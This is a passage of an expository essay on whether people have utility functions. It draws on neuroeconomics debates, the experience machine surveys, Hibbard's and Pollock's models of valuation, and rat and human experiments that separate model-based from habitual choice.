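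The billiards formula and the sharpshooter's function are both "as if" descriptions, but the billiards formula makes predictions that can fail. A physicist can put the balls in a new position, calculate the best shot before the player takes it, and be proved wrong. In the thread about the traveller, the commenter defending utility functions compared them to equations for catching a ball, and wrote that nobody thinks people have an internal representation of utility that they try to maximise. The original defence of utility functions as universal models was therefore not meant to show that the brain contains one. In a note added in 2011, the commenter wrote that the mind works "a lot more like that" than they had thought.

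Friedman's argument is strongest for tasks that people practise. If someone tilts the billiard table slightly, a physicist can add the tilt to the equations and calculate the right shot at once, while a player will probably miss until he adapts. Choosing a pension is more like playing on the newly tilted table, because people do it only a few times and may wait decades to find out how well they did.

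The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further than Friedman in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, which they circulated in 2005. They were responding to neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic decisions, and they doubted that it had much to offer economics. Bernheim (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, shares many of their concerns and expresses the reasoning in symbols. A decision y depends on conditions that economists observe, such as prices and taxes, which he calls x, and on everything else, which he calls ω:

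y = f(x, ω)

Neuroscientists want to know what happens between the conditions and the decision. The conditions produce neural activity z = Z(x, ω), and this activity, together with the conditions, produces the decision y = Y(z, x, ω). Economists mostly want to know how decisions vary with x. If two theories of the brain disagree about Z and Y but predict the same response to a sales tax, an economist studying the tax doesn't need to choose between them. If they predict different responses, she can in principle find out which is right by observing what people buy, without scanning their brains.

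Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec made the opposing case by comparing the mind to a firm. Economists once treated a firm as a box that turns labour and capital into products, and they learned a lot when they looked at the contracts inside. Bernheim finds the comparison misleading because people trade with each other inside firms, so the inside of a firm was already part of economics, whereas nobody trades inside a mind. He adds that economists could have spent a century studying the physics and engineering of production, but did not. Each mechanism also contains a more basic one, and he asks whether good economics requires following them all the way down to string theory.

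A better reason to want a mechanism is that it may predict things a table of utilities leaves out. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes one candidate, the decision field theory of the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend. In this theory, a person's attention shifts between the possible payoffs, support for each action builds up, and she acts when support for one reaches a threshold. If she starts by leaning towards the status quo and has little time, the threshold is low and she will often stick with what she has. With more time, she is more likely to switch to a better option. The utilities of the two options don't, by themselves, predict this effect of time.

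Gul and Pesendorfer's side can answer that a deadline is an observable condition, so an economist could include it in x and measure its effect directly. But she would first need a reason to think of it, and Bernheim allows that knowledge of the brain might help economists choose which variables to include. He also points out that the choice data they need are sometimes unavailable and rarely come from ideal conditions. He thinks success is possible but not guaranteed.

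Even if economists are right to ignore the mind, their reasons for doing so do not support the argument from the world model. Bernheim describes preferences and utility functions as constructs that economists invent to summarise patterns in behaviour. This is the as-if reading, but the argument from the world model requires the mechanistic reading.

### What a non-trivial ascription must do

A utility function distinguishes a person from a stuck thermostat only if it predicts choices that we did not use to construct it. Suppose a traveller is choosing among ten destinations. We can offer her two of them in 45 ways, and three or more in 968 ways. If her choices from the 45 pairs fit a single ranking, that ranking predicts her choice in each of the other 968 cases, and any of those predictions could be wrong. If we treat each destination as a new outcome whenever the list of options changes,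 her choices from the 45 pairs predict nothing about the other 968.

The function also has to be simpler than a list of the choices it describes. A ranking of ten destinations takes ten lines, while a complete record of what the traveller would choose from every list of two or more takes 1,013. The two requirements are connected, because a description that needs a new entry for every choice cannot predict the next one. However, a short description that is often wrong may be worse than a longer one that includes the person's mood or how much time she had.

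These two requirements are enough for the as-if reading. The mechanistic reading also requires the function to correspond to something inside the person that exists before the choice and helps produce it. Piantadosi and Hayden describe two choosers who always make the same choices between gambles, although only one of them calculates values. Both would meet the first two requirements, but only the one who calculates values would meet the third. A good way to test for the third is to change the internal quantity and see whether the choices change as the function predicts.

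The working thermostat passes this test in part. Its dial is set to 20°C, and turning it to 22°C raises the temperature at which the heating comes on by two degrees. So the 20 in u(T) = −|T − 20| corresponds to something real. But the thermostat contains nothing that works out how close each possible action would bring the room to 20°C. A device that used this function to choose its actions would open the windows on a hot day if it were connected to a motor that could do so, but the thermostat would not, even with the same motor.

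The man with the raincoat, the umbrella and the hat is a harder case. His scores for dryness, coolness and convenience predict what he will take if someone offers him a poncho, provided we know how it scores. They are also simpler than a list of his choices, and they exist in his brain, so they pass all three tests. But they don't form a utility function, because he decides by counting which option wins on more scores.

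## Valuing states of the world, and how a brain could value so many

The man's scores for dryness, coolness and convenience all describe how the walk will feel to him. If every score in every brain were like this, people's utility functions would be perception-determined, meaning that the value of an outcome would depend only on the experiences the agent will have. A utility function equal to pleasure minus pain is perception-determined, but one equal to the number of people alive is not, because that number can change without the agent noticing. If people valued only their own experiences, the fourth premise of the argument from the world model, that the brain evaluates predicted states of the world, would hold for only a tiny part of the world.

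### Whether people can value more than their own experiences

According to one argument, every human utility function must be perception-determined. The outside world affects a person's decisions only through its effects on her mind, so if her mind were in the same state, she would decide the same way whatever was happening outside it. So she must be evaluating states of mind, and she can choose only between experiences she expects to have. If she says she would die to save other people, a defender of this view replies that she must expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her life.

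Peter de Blanc answers this argument in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*. He describes a person who predicts the futures that might follow from a plan, gives each one a number, and averages the numbers, weighted by probability. The argument is right that all of this happens in her present mind. But each predicted future contains many things besides her own future mind, and the number can depend on any of them, such as how many people have ice cream. Her preferences will still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The mistake in the argument is to confuse the mind doing the calculation with the future mind it predicts. Similarly, an accountant in Leeds can value a factory in Peru using only the papers on her desk.

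De Blanc also doubts that anyone could feel a lifetime's worth of satisfaction in a few moments, though he supports this only with a guess about how brains keep count of pleasure. His main reply shows that people could value things they will never experience, but not that they do.

A commenter on the post proposed a test in which a woman's best friend is dying and she can choose one of two pills. If he swallows pill A, he recovers, but she will believe for the rest of her life that he died, and she will never see him again. If she swallows pill B, he dies, but she will believe that he recovered and moved to another planet, and she will sometimes hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Pill B gives her better experiences, but the commenter presumed people would choose pill A.

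Any guilt she felt about choosing B would end when she swallowed it, so a defender can't easily use guilt to explain her choice. Another commenter suggested that the person who would die for others enjoys thinking of herself as someone who would do that. Applied to the pills, this means that a few moments of pride outweigh decades of grief. It also doesn't explain why saving her friend would make her proud if she doesn't care whether he lives.

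### The experience machine

The commenter collected no data on the pills, but researchers have surveyed people about a similar and much more famous case. In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose two years of experiences at a time and don't know you are in the tank while they last. In his 1989 version, you enter for the rest of your life.

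Nozick thinks we would refuse, and he suggests three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build. He then imagines other machines that supply what the first one lacks, including a "result machine" that produces in the world whatever results you would have produced yourself. He thinks something would still be missing, because these machines live our lives for us.

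Philosophers usually discuss the machine as an objection to hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. The argument from the world model instead concerns whether anything besides expected experience affects what people choose. Some answers that complicate the debate about well-being are useful here.

Most people do refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of the people the philosopher Dan Weijers asked about the 1974 version would stay out, and 71% of those Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked about a shorter version would too. But about a third of the people who refused in Weijers's study didn't accept part of the scenario. Some worried, for example, that the machine would break down. Someone who cares only about her experiences might refuse for that reason too.

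Other refusers said they had responsibilities to other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such answers as a possible failure to follow the instructions, since the question is about what is best for the person who enters. But they are direct evidence of what people value. Someone who stays out for her husband's sake cares about more than her own experiences, because inside the machine she would never know that he missed her.

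People might also refuse simply because they prefer to leave things as they are, which psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. According to Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 87% would stay if their real life was in a maximum security prison, and 50% would stay if they were really a millionaire in Monaco. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that only 13% chose reality when already in the machine, but this figure fits only the prison version.)

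If status quo bias explains the refusals, they aren't good evidence that people value contact with reality. But they don't support perception-determined utility either. A person who wanted only the best experiences would enter a machine that offered them, whatever she was used to. Someone who refuses out of attachment to her present life either values something else or is making a mistake, and only the idealised reading of utility lets us ignore the mistake.

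Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine without knowing it and had nearly all his best experiences there. Of 82 people, 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Choosing for someone else also seems to matter. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, notes that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

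Rowland objects that Boris's life in the machine is much more pleasant, so a person could value reality and still think Boris should give it up. When Rowland rewrote the story to make both lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

His survey had no box for "it makes no difference", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious mistake. Rowland answers that only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference, and that indifferent people should have ticked the two boxes about equally often. On that assumption, since eight people chose the machine, probably at most about sixteen were indifferent, leaving around 65 who preferred reality. Some of these preferences may be very weak, since someone who suspects that reality might matter a little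 has a reason to choose it when they lose nothing by doing so.

Even a weak preference of this kind is incompatible with a perception-determined utility function, which would value the two lives equally. The evidence comes from questionnaires about impossible machines, answered mostly by students or online volunteers. Still, the answers suggest that many people care whether their experiences are real, and that a large enough difference in pleasure can outweigh that concern.

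### A function of the model

Another objection in the comments on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* is that, even if all this is true, utility depends only on perception. An agent knows about the world only through its senses, including those that monitor its own body. Before it can evaluate a state of the world, it has to reconstruct that state from what it has perceived. So any utility function it can calculate is a function of sense data, even if it seems to be about something else.

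We can settle this by writing the calculation in two steps, with the model as a function of the history of observations and utility as a function of the model. Hibbard (2012) provides a suitable notation in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He was writing about artificial agents, but he took the idea from his own experience. His dogs were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen and, since he couldn't hear them, that they were resting. He cared whether they were happy, and he judged that they were from his model of the world rather than from observing them at that moment.

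Let h be the history of everything the agent has done and observed so far. The first step selects the model q₀ that best explains this history:

q₀ = the model q that maximises P(h|q) ρ(q)

Here P(h|q) is the probability that model q would produce the history, and ρ(q) is how plausible the model was to begin with, with simpler models more plausible. The second step calculates utility from the model:

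u(h) = Σ P(z|h, q₀) u_q₀(h, z)

The sum runs over z, the ways the hidden parts of the world might have developed according to the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hibbard's model gives a 90% chance that the dogs are resting happily, with a utility of 1, and a 10% chance that they are shut out in the rain, with a utility of 0. The sum is then 0.9. If he hears scratching at the back door and the chance that they are resting falls to 20%, the sum falls to 0.2. The scratching changes the sum only because it is evidence about the dogs.

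The objection is therefore right that utility is a function of the history, but this doesn't mean utility depends only on experience, because the history also includes actions, and the model uses them to interpret the observations. Suppose the woman has the same conversations with her friend in two possible futures. In one he recovered and moved away, and in the other she swallowed pill B. According to her present model, the pill ends her chance of saving him and causes hallucinations, so the probability that he is alive is high in the first future and very low in the second. The two futures therefore have different utilities, even though her later experiences are the same in both.

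For this to work, she has to evaluate both futures with the model she has when she chooses. After pill B she will have forgotten about the pill, and using a model built from her remaining memories, she would believe that he is well. The calculation can't guarantee that she gets what she wants. If her present model is wrong about which pill does what, she may choose the wrong one and never find out.

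Hibbard uses the two-step definition to explain why an agent might refuse to deceive itself. He considers a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any it likes. An agent that wants pleasing observations has a reason to use it. In one of his examples, an agent instead scores a point whenever its last action matches a certain feature of the world. It can observe this feature as long as it leaves the box alone. The agent can predict the feature on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it used the box, it would lose track of the feature and average only 0.5.

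He shows this with examples but does not prove it for agents in general. He also notes that an agent in a perfectly predictable world would no longer need to observe it after learning the right model. Still, his examples show that an agent that has only its observations to rely on can have a reason to protect its contact with reality.

### Too many states to rank

If people can value any feature of a predicted world, they face a practical problem, because the number of possible states is enormous. In *Evaluative Cognition*, John Pollock uses this problem to work out what form a brain's values could take. Even if only 300 yes-or-no features of the world affected how someone should act, which he considers far too few, there would be 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰. That is more than the number of elementary particles in the universe, which is about 10⁷⁸ by the estimate he uses.

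This is a problem for anyone who takes literally the usual derivation of utilities from a ranking. Decision theorists need only assume that the ranking exists, but Pollock asks whether a brain could store one and calculate values from it. A brain could not store a ranking of complete states, and partial descriptions, such as "raining, with milk in the fridge", are even more numerous.

Pollock tries to shrink the ranking by leaving out descriptions that contain nothing the person cares about, and descriptions that only add something irrelevant to one already on the list. If the list has "milk in the fridge", for example, it doesn't need "milk in the fridge and an even number of clouds". That leaves the combinations of things she cares about.

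His figures for these need some correction. He begins with 600 simple descriptions, a yes and a no for each of the 300 features, and supposes that 30 of the descriptions matter. This would leave 2⁵⁷⁰ combinations of neutral descriptions, but he writes 2⁵⁴⁰, which is correct if both the yes and the no matter for 30 features. Then 60 descriptions matter, and he counts 2⁶⁰ combinations to rank. He gives this as about 8 × 10¹⁹, but it is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. The count also includes contradictions, such as "raining and not raining". Without those, each feature can be present, absent or unmentioned, so there are 3³⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10¹⁴.

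The ranking is still too big for a brain to store. Pollock cites Thomas Landauer's estimate that human memory holds around 10⁹ bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 150 features that matter, which is closer to what Pollock thinks people need, there are 3¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10⁷¹. No brain could store that many items, even if Landauer's estimate were a billion times too low. The number is smaller than the number of particles in the universe, contrary to what Pollock says.

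### Adding values, with exceptions

Pollock's solution is to store numbers for simple things and calculate the rest. A ranking can't be shortened this way. If someone prefers a concert to the cinema and the cinema to a free drink, we can't tell from the order whether she would prefer the concert to the cinema with a free drink. If she values them at 10, 7 and 2, the cinema with the drink is worth 9 and she would still choose the concert, provided the drink is worth as much to her at the cinema as anywhere else.

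That proviso often fails. Pollock's example is a playful friend who offers you vanilla ice cream if you eat a dill pickle first. The ice cream is worth much less after the pickle, so the store needs a separate entry for the combination. With numbers added, a small store might look like this:

| Description | Value |
|---|---|
| Ice cream | 6 |
| Dill pickle | 1 |
| Sunshine | 3 |
| Ice cream straight after a dill pickle | −1 |

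To value a situation, the brain adds up the entries that apply to it. Anything without an entry, such as the colour of the friend's car, counts as 0, and an entry for a combination replaces the entries for its parts. On a sunny day, accepting the offer is worth 3 − 1 = 2, while declining it is worth 3, so she declines. If the store had no entry for the combination, accepting would be worth 3 + 6 + 1 = 10.

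Exceptions can overlap. Suppose she especially enjoys ice cream in the sun, so the store also has an entry of 11 for the two together, instead of the 9 that addition would give. Both combinations include the ice cream, so adding their values would count it twice. Pollock's rule is to subtract the value of the shared part, which gives −1 + 11 − 6 = 4. Accepting is now better than declining, and this took only one more entry in the store.

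A store of this kind for 150 features would need around 300 entries plus the exceptions. Even if every pair of entries needed an exception, there would be fewer than 45,000 exceptions. The advantage in size disappears only if the brain can't calculate the values of most larger combinations from smaller ones. Pollock argues that it is reasonable to expect things to have their usual effects, including their effects on how much we like a situation, unless there is a reason to think otherwise. That is a sensible rule for an agent to follow, but we would need research on people to learn how often their values add up.

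The calculation is even easier because a person choosing needs only the difference in value between her options. In the first version of the example, the sunshine adds 3 whether she accepts or not, so she can ignore it. She can ignore nearly everything else in the universe for the same reason.

Pollock suggests that we represent values much as we represent lengths, as quantities without numerals, so we could add them without being aware of any numbers. People can see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either, and they can draw a shape whose area is roughly the average of three irregular ones. In the same way, he suggests, we can tell whether we like one thing a lot better than another or only a little. To evaluate a plan, we imagine how it might turn out, notice how much we would like each result, and roughly average these impressions.

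This account is plausible, but showing that a brain could work this way doesn't show that it does. Pollock assumes that agents evaluate plans roughly as decision theory describes, then shows that a stored ranking couldn't support this but stored numbers could. A brain might avoid the problem by never giving whole situations a value. The man with the raincoat has just nine scores and never adds them up. The chooser who decides between gambles on whichever feature differs more doesn't need a total either. So the argument supports only the claim that if a brain does evaluate a vast number of states consistently, it must calculate most of the values when it needs them.

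### Where the stored values come from

A designer could fill a simple machine's store of values in advance. Pollock argues that this wouldn't work for a person. To give democracy a value, a brain must be able to represent it, which takes considerable knowledge of the world. Even "mother" is a complicated concept. Evolution would have had to build in a detailed model of the world along with the values, and the person would be helpless wherever the world didn't match it. Since people learn their models, they must also add values to the store as they learn. Hibbard reaches a similar conclusion about artificial agents. A designer can specify in advance what the agent should care about, but the agent then has to find something in its learned model that fits the specification, and it may fail.

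Pollock looks for the source of these learned values in how people correct their desires. He describes a woman who longs to travel abroad. When she goes, the flights bore her, she hates the food, and being surrounded by strangers who speak another language frightens her. If she still wanted to travel just as much, we would think her irrational. This suggests that her desire worked like a prediction that she would enjoy travelling, and the prediction was wrong.

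Desires aren't simply predictions, however, because what someone wants can differ from what she expects to enjoy. Pollock knows he always enjoys skiing, but this doesn't make him want to go. The smell of garlic can make someone want a dish even though she knows it won't taste as good as it smells and will upset her stomach.

He also separates two things that we call liking. One is a general attitude towards a kind of situation, such as liking foreign travel. The other is the satisfaction someone feels at the time. A person might travel abroad for years without ever enjoying it and still sincerely say that she likes it, because she hasn't noticed the pattern. Pollock thinks that the general attitudes make up the store and that felt satisfaction ultimately corrects them. An accurate entry for travel would be the total change in her satisfaction that travel can be expected to cause over time.

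Felt satisfaction begins with bodily states such as hunger, thirst and pain, which affect how much we like a situation before we have any concepts. According to Pollock, conditioning then gives some beliefs the same effect, so that a child who has burned her finger comes to dislike the thought of touching a flame. A few simple concepts may be innate, such as a field mouse's concept of the shape of a hawk's shadow. He admits that conditioning is a crude way to come to value democracy and leaves open whether it can explain all our social values.

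Pollock's account starts with satisfaction, but he uses the experience machine to show that it doesn't bring back perception-determined utility. He would like to construct a unified theory of physics, and the machine could convince him that he had done it, but he doesn't think this is a reason to enter. In his view, the value of a situation depends on how much a person would like it if she had true beliefs about it. By this standard the woman should choose pill A, because knowing the truth would delight her after pill A and make her miserable after pill B.

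Adding up satisfaction over time may still leave out something people value. Nozick asks us to draw a graph of a person's happiness over her life. If happiness rises steadily in one life and falls in another, and the total is the same, most of us would prefer the first, and he thinks we would give up some happiness to get it. A sum over time can't represent this preference, because it gives the two lives the same value. A utility function over whole lives could represent it if it took the order of events into account.

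The distinction between desire and liking also makes it harder to say what a scientist should measure. Suppose Pollock turns down a weekend of skiing to stay at home, although he would have enjoyed the skiing more. A utility function based on his choice ranks home above skiing, while one based on his enjoyment reverses the order. Both could be consistent and last for years. The strong conclusion requires a single function, so its defenders would have to say which of these it is.

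### Whether values computed on demand are a utility function

A brain could have a utility function without storing a value for every state. A pocket calculator works out sums by following a rule for addition, without storing a list of all the answers. In the same way, the ice cream store and its rules assign a number to every situation, including ones that have never come up. If those numbers guided a person's choices, she would have a utility function on the mechanistic reading, because her brain would compute and use the quantities that the function describes. To use them in choosing between gambles, she would also have to weight them by probability. Pollock's rough averaging would do this only approximately, so she might make inconsistent choices when the options were nearly equal.

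The calculator's answers amount to a function because it gives the same one every time we enter the same sum, but a brain might not be this consistent. Pollock describes a person as evaluating a future by picking out a short list of features that she expects to affect how much she likes it. Suppose she is considering a job, and her store contains 4 for the salary, −3 for the commute and 2 for the colleagues. The whole job is worth 3, so she should take it if turning it down is worth 0. She will take it if she thinks only of the salary and the commute, which add up to 1, but turn it down if she thinks only of the commute and the colleagues, which add up to −1. Her choice depends on which features she thinks of, even though the values in her store stay the same, and the way someone describes the job could easily affect which ones come to mind.

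We could say that her real utility for the job is 3 and that she sometimes miscalculates it. This is reasonable if the entries exist and she would use all of them given more time, but it relies on the idealised reading.

Learning raises a similar question. Before her first trip, the traveller might have stored a value of 3 for foreign food, and afterwards −2. Her utility function has changed if it consists of these stored values, but if it consists of her underlying tendency to enjoy some things and not others, it may have stayed the same while her estimate of it improved. The second description makes her values look more stable, at least until her model's categories change and the old entries no longer match anything in it. But if Pollock is right that conditioning lets beliefs affect satisfaction, the trip could also have changed what she enjoys. For example, a few frightening weeks abroad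 might make her dislike food she would have loved at home.

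## Evidence that people and animals choose by consulting a world model

Experimenters can test Pollock's idea that a brain works out most values when it needs them. If an animal values an action by consulting a model, its behaviour should change as soon as the value of the outcome changes, before it has tried the action again. If it relies on a record of how rewarding the action has been, it should behave as before until new experience corrects the record. Experimenters have tried to distinguish these possibilities for nearly a century, often using rats and levers.

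### Three ways to value a lever

The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan and his colleagues distinguish model-free, model-based and Pavlovian evaluation. Suppose a hungry rat has learned that a lever delivers cheese on 80% of presses. Cheese is worth 10 to the rat and an empty tray is worth 0. One evening, away from the lever, the rat eats poisoned cheese and becomes violently ill, so cheese is now worth −10. The next morning, an experimenter puts the rat back in front of the lever.

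Model-free evaluation values an action by a stored record of how well it has paid before. A standard rule for updating the record is

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where Q is the stored value of pressing, r is the reward the rat has just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference r − Q is the prediction error. If α is 0.1, the first piece of cheese raises Q from 0 to 1 and the second raises it to 1.9. After many presses Q hovers around 8, the average payoff. The illness doesn't change Q, because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since. So in the morning pressing still has a stored value of about 8, and the rat presses. It would have to earn and eat six pieces of poisoned cheese in a row before Q fell below zero.

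Model-based evaluation values an action by predicting its outcome and valuing that outcome now. This is the expected utility of pressing, summed over the possible outcomes o:

Q(press) = Σ P(o | press) U(o)

Before the poisoning, this gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Afterwards, it gives 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8. Leaving the lever alone is worth 0, so the rat stops without another press. The two methods give different answers only after the poisoning.

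In Pavlovian evaluation, an animal predicts something good or bad, and the prediction triggers a response that evolution has attached to things of that kind, such as approaching food or freezing at a sign of danger. The animal doesn't compare actions. If the lever has come to signal cheese, the rat may walk up to it and gnaw it, even if gnawing delivers nothing. After the poisoning, the rat still approaches if it relies on a stored value of 8 for the lever as a signal. If it instead predicts cheese and values the cheese afresh, the lever signals something worth −8, and the rat backs away.

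Wayne Hershberger showed in 1986 that such responses can persist even when they fail. In his experiment, chicks kept chasing a food cup that retreated twice as fast as they approached it, although it came towards them if they walked away.

### Tolman's latent learning

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists thought that animals learn simply by repeating actions that have brought rewards. The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought that rats also learn the layout of their surroundings. In an experiment he published with Charles Honzik in 1930, hungry rats ran a maze with 14 choice points once a day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards.

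For the first ten days, the third group entered about as many blind alleys as the rats that never found food. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, they entered about as few as the rats that had found food all along. Tolman called this latent learning, because the rats had learned the maze without showing it.

The update rule has trouble explaining this. By day 11 no turn had earned food, and one meal should have raised the stored values only slightly. A rat with a model of the maze needed only to learn that there was now food to reach.

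The unfed rats may have been getting a reward after all, since the experimenters took them out of the maze when they reached the end. That could explain why even the rats that never found food improved a little. It explains the sudden drop in errors less convincingly, since being taken out of the maze was no more rewarding on day 11 than on day 10.

### Devaluing the reward

The poisoned cheese is a version of a test that Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed around 1980. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they either let it eat its fill of the pellets or make it feel sick after eating them. Finally, they return it to the lever but deliver no pellets, so that it has to rely on what it already knows and can't learn from eating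 new pellets that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

Rats press a lever less for food they no longer want, unless they have had long training. In an experiment Adams reported in 1982, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back, while rats that had made 500 did not. The usual explanation is that practice shifts control from model-based evaluation to habit. Damage to the brain areas associated with one kind of control leaves the other working more or less independently, which supports this explanation.

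The main evidence of such a shift in people came from a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues. They taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks when certain patterns appeared on a screen, training 16 of them for one day and 15 for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterward, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

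De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by long training and failed each time. Two of the attempts closely copied Tricomi's experiment. In one, with 64 people, the short-training group made an average of 1,897 presses and the long-training group 8,642. After eating their fill of one snack, the short-training group pressed 0.24 times a second less for that snack and 0.42 times a second more for the other. The long-training group pressed 0.40 times a second less and 0.44 times a second more. Long training therefore had not made people less sensitive to what they wanted. The other copy, with 51 people, also found no effect of training.

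De Wit and colleagues' study differed from the original in small ways. They reminded people every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more of a snack, whereas Tricomi had told them only on the first day. They suspect this didn't matter much, but the daily reminders might have kept the long-training group thinking about what they wanted.

Two later teams also found no effect of training length but drew a different conclusion. Most of their participants barely changed their pressing after eating their fill, so the researchers suggested that the task creates habits within a day, after which more training would make no difference. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that someone who has eaten enough popcorn may still want to earn some for later, or may press because there is nothing else to do.

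In a version of the experiment that used money, 107 students pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each of which added to their pay. The students then read that one of the two would now cost them money. Seventy-one clearly stopped working for that one, including 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days but only 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. Most of the other 36 also cut back, but by less.

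The people who cut back least tended to give the devalued picture a better rating, which suggests that some had misunderstood the message. The correlation between the ratings and the change in pressing was only 0.32, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found lower correlations, 0.20 and 0.28, when they reanalysed the two earlier teams' data. So failed devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits, but the correlations are too weak to show that it explains all of them.

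In another test for habits, experimenters arrange for pressing to prevent the reward, rather than making the reward worthless. Anyone who wants the reward should then stop pressing. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, conclude that this test doesn't detect habits in people either.

People may still have habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly, although the same people responded according to their goals when they had more time. But in most of the experiments above, people stopped working for something once they no longer wanted it, even after thousands of presses, as the argument from the world model implies they should.

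### Values that have to be inferred

Sensory preconditioning tests whether an animal can value a signal that has never been followed by a reward, whereas in a devaluation experiment the animal has already earned the reward by pressing the lever. Experimenters first present cue A followed by cue B with no reward, then B followed by food, and finally A alone. Under the update rule, A should have a stored value of 0, because food has never followed it. But an animal that steps through its model, from A to B and from B to food, should expect food. Rats do respond to A as though food were coming.

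Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012), in *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, used this design to study the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes. When they temporarily inactivated the region during the final test, rats stopped responding normally to A but still responded to B. So without it, the rats could use a stored ("cached") value they had learned directly, but not one they had to infer.

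Wang, Howard and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions*, ran a similar experiment with 47 hungry people. The cues were abstract symbols and the rewards were pleasant food smells, such as strawberry or pizza. After the learning stages, 24 people received 40 seconds of magnetic stimulation intended to disrupt a network that includes the orbitofrontal cortex, and 23 received a much weaker dose. The group given the stronger stimulation predicted a food smell less often after A than the other group did (p = 0.020). The groups didn't differ significantly in their predictions after B (p = 0.245) or in how well they remembered which symbols went together.

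The human result is weaker evidence than the result from rats. The magnetic coil can't reach the orbitofrontal cortex directly, so Wang and colleagues stimulated a connected area nearer the surface. The two doses also felt different to participants. Participants responded by naming the smell they expected, which shows that they could infer an outcome but not that they used its value to choose.

The animal might instead respond to A without inference in the final test, because it remembered A when B came before the food and A gained a stored value then. Wang and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this fully explains the response. A cue with a stored value can usually reward an animal by itself, but A can't. Responses to A also weaken when experimenters devalue the food. And if both cues had stored values of the same kind, inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex during the final test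 should have affected responses to both. Wang and colleagues accept that some of this earlier learning may happen alongside inference.

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, review experiments in which rats chose between different kinds and amounts of food pellets. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex did not change the choices of well-trained rats. But feeding a rat one kind of pellet beforehand normally shifts its choices in a way that depends on which kind it prefers, and inactivation abolished this pattern. These results do not establish that the orbitofrontal cortex does all of the brain's model-based evaluation.

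This fits the results from Jones and colleagues, but Zhou and colleagues also note that rats without a working orbitofrontal cortex can generally still adjust their lever pressing after devaluation, while they have trouble adjusting their responses to cues. Without this region, the rat with the poisoned cheese could probably stop pressing, but it might still approach a light that had signalled cheese. Different parts of the brain seem to use a model for different purposes.

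### The two-step task

Devaluation usually gives one chance to observe a change in behaviour. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman, Dayan and colleagues (2011) devised a task that tests people repeatedly. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. On the second screen, they chose between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

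The informative trials are those in which a symbol leads to the unusual screen. Suppose Ann picks the left symbol, which usually leads to pink, but gets blue and wins. Suppose also that everything had a value of 0.5 before this trial, a win is worth 1, and her learning rate is 0.2.

- With model-free evaluation, the left symbol rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, and the right symbol stays at 0.5. She should choose left again.
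- With model-based evaluation, the winning option on the blue screen rises to 0.6. The left symbol is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and the right symbol is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. She should switch to right, since it is more likely to take her back to blue.

Daw and colleagues found signs of both. People were more likely to repeat a choice that had led to a win, but this effect depended on whether the win had come after a usual or an unusual screen. To estimate the balance for each person, they fitted a weighted average:

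Q = w × (model-based value) + (1 − w) × (model-free value)

The median weight w was 0.39, and for half the participants it lay between 0.29 and 0.59. In the example, a weight of 0.39 gives left a value of 0.57 and right a value of 0.53, so Ann would lean towards repeating her choice. With a weight above about 0.71, she would lean towards switching. Many later experiments found a similar mixture. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* (2018) cites more than a dozen studies of people in this line of work, and reports that in much of it a mixture explains choices better than either method alone.

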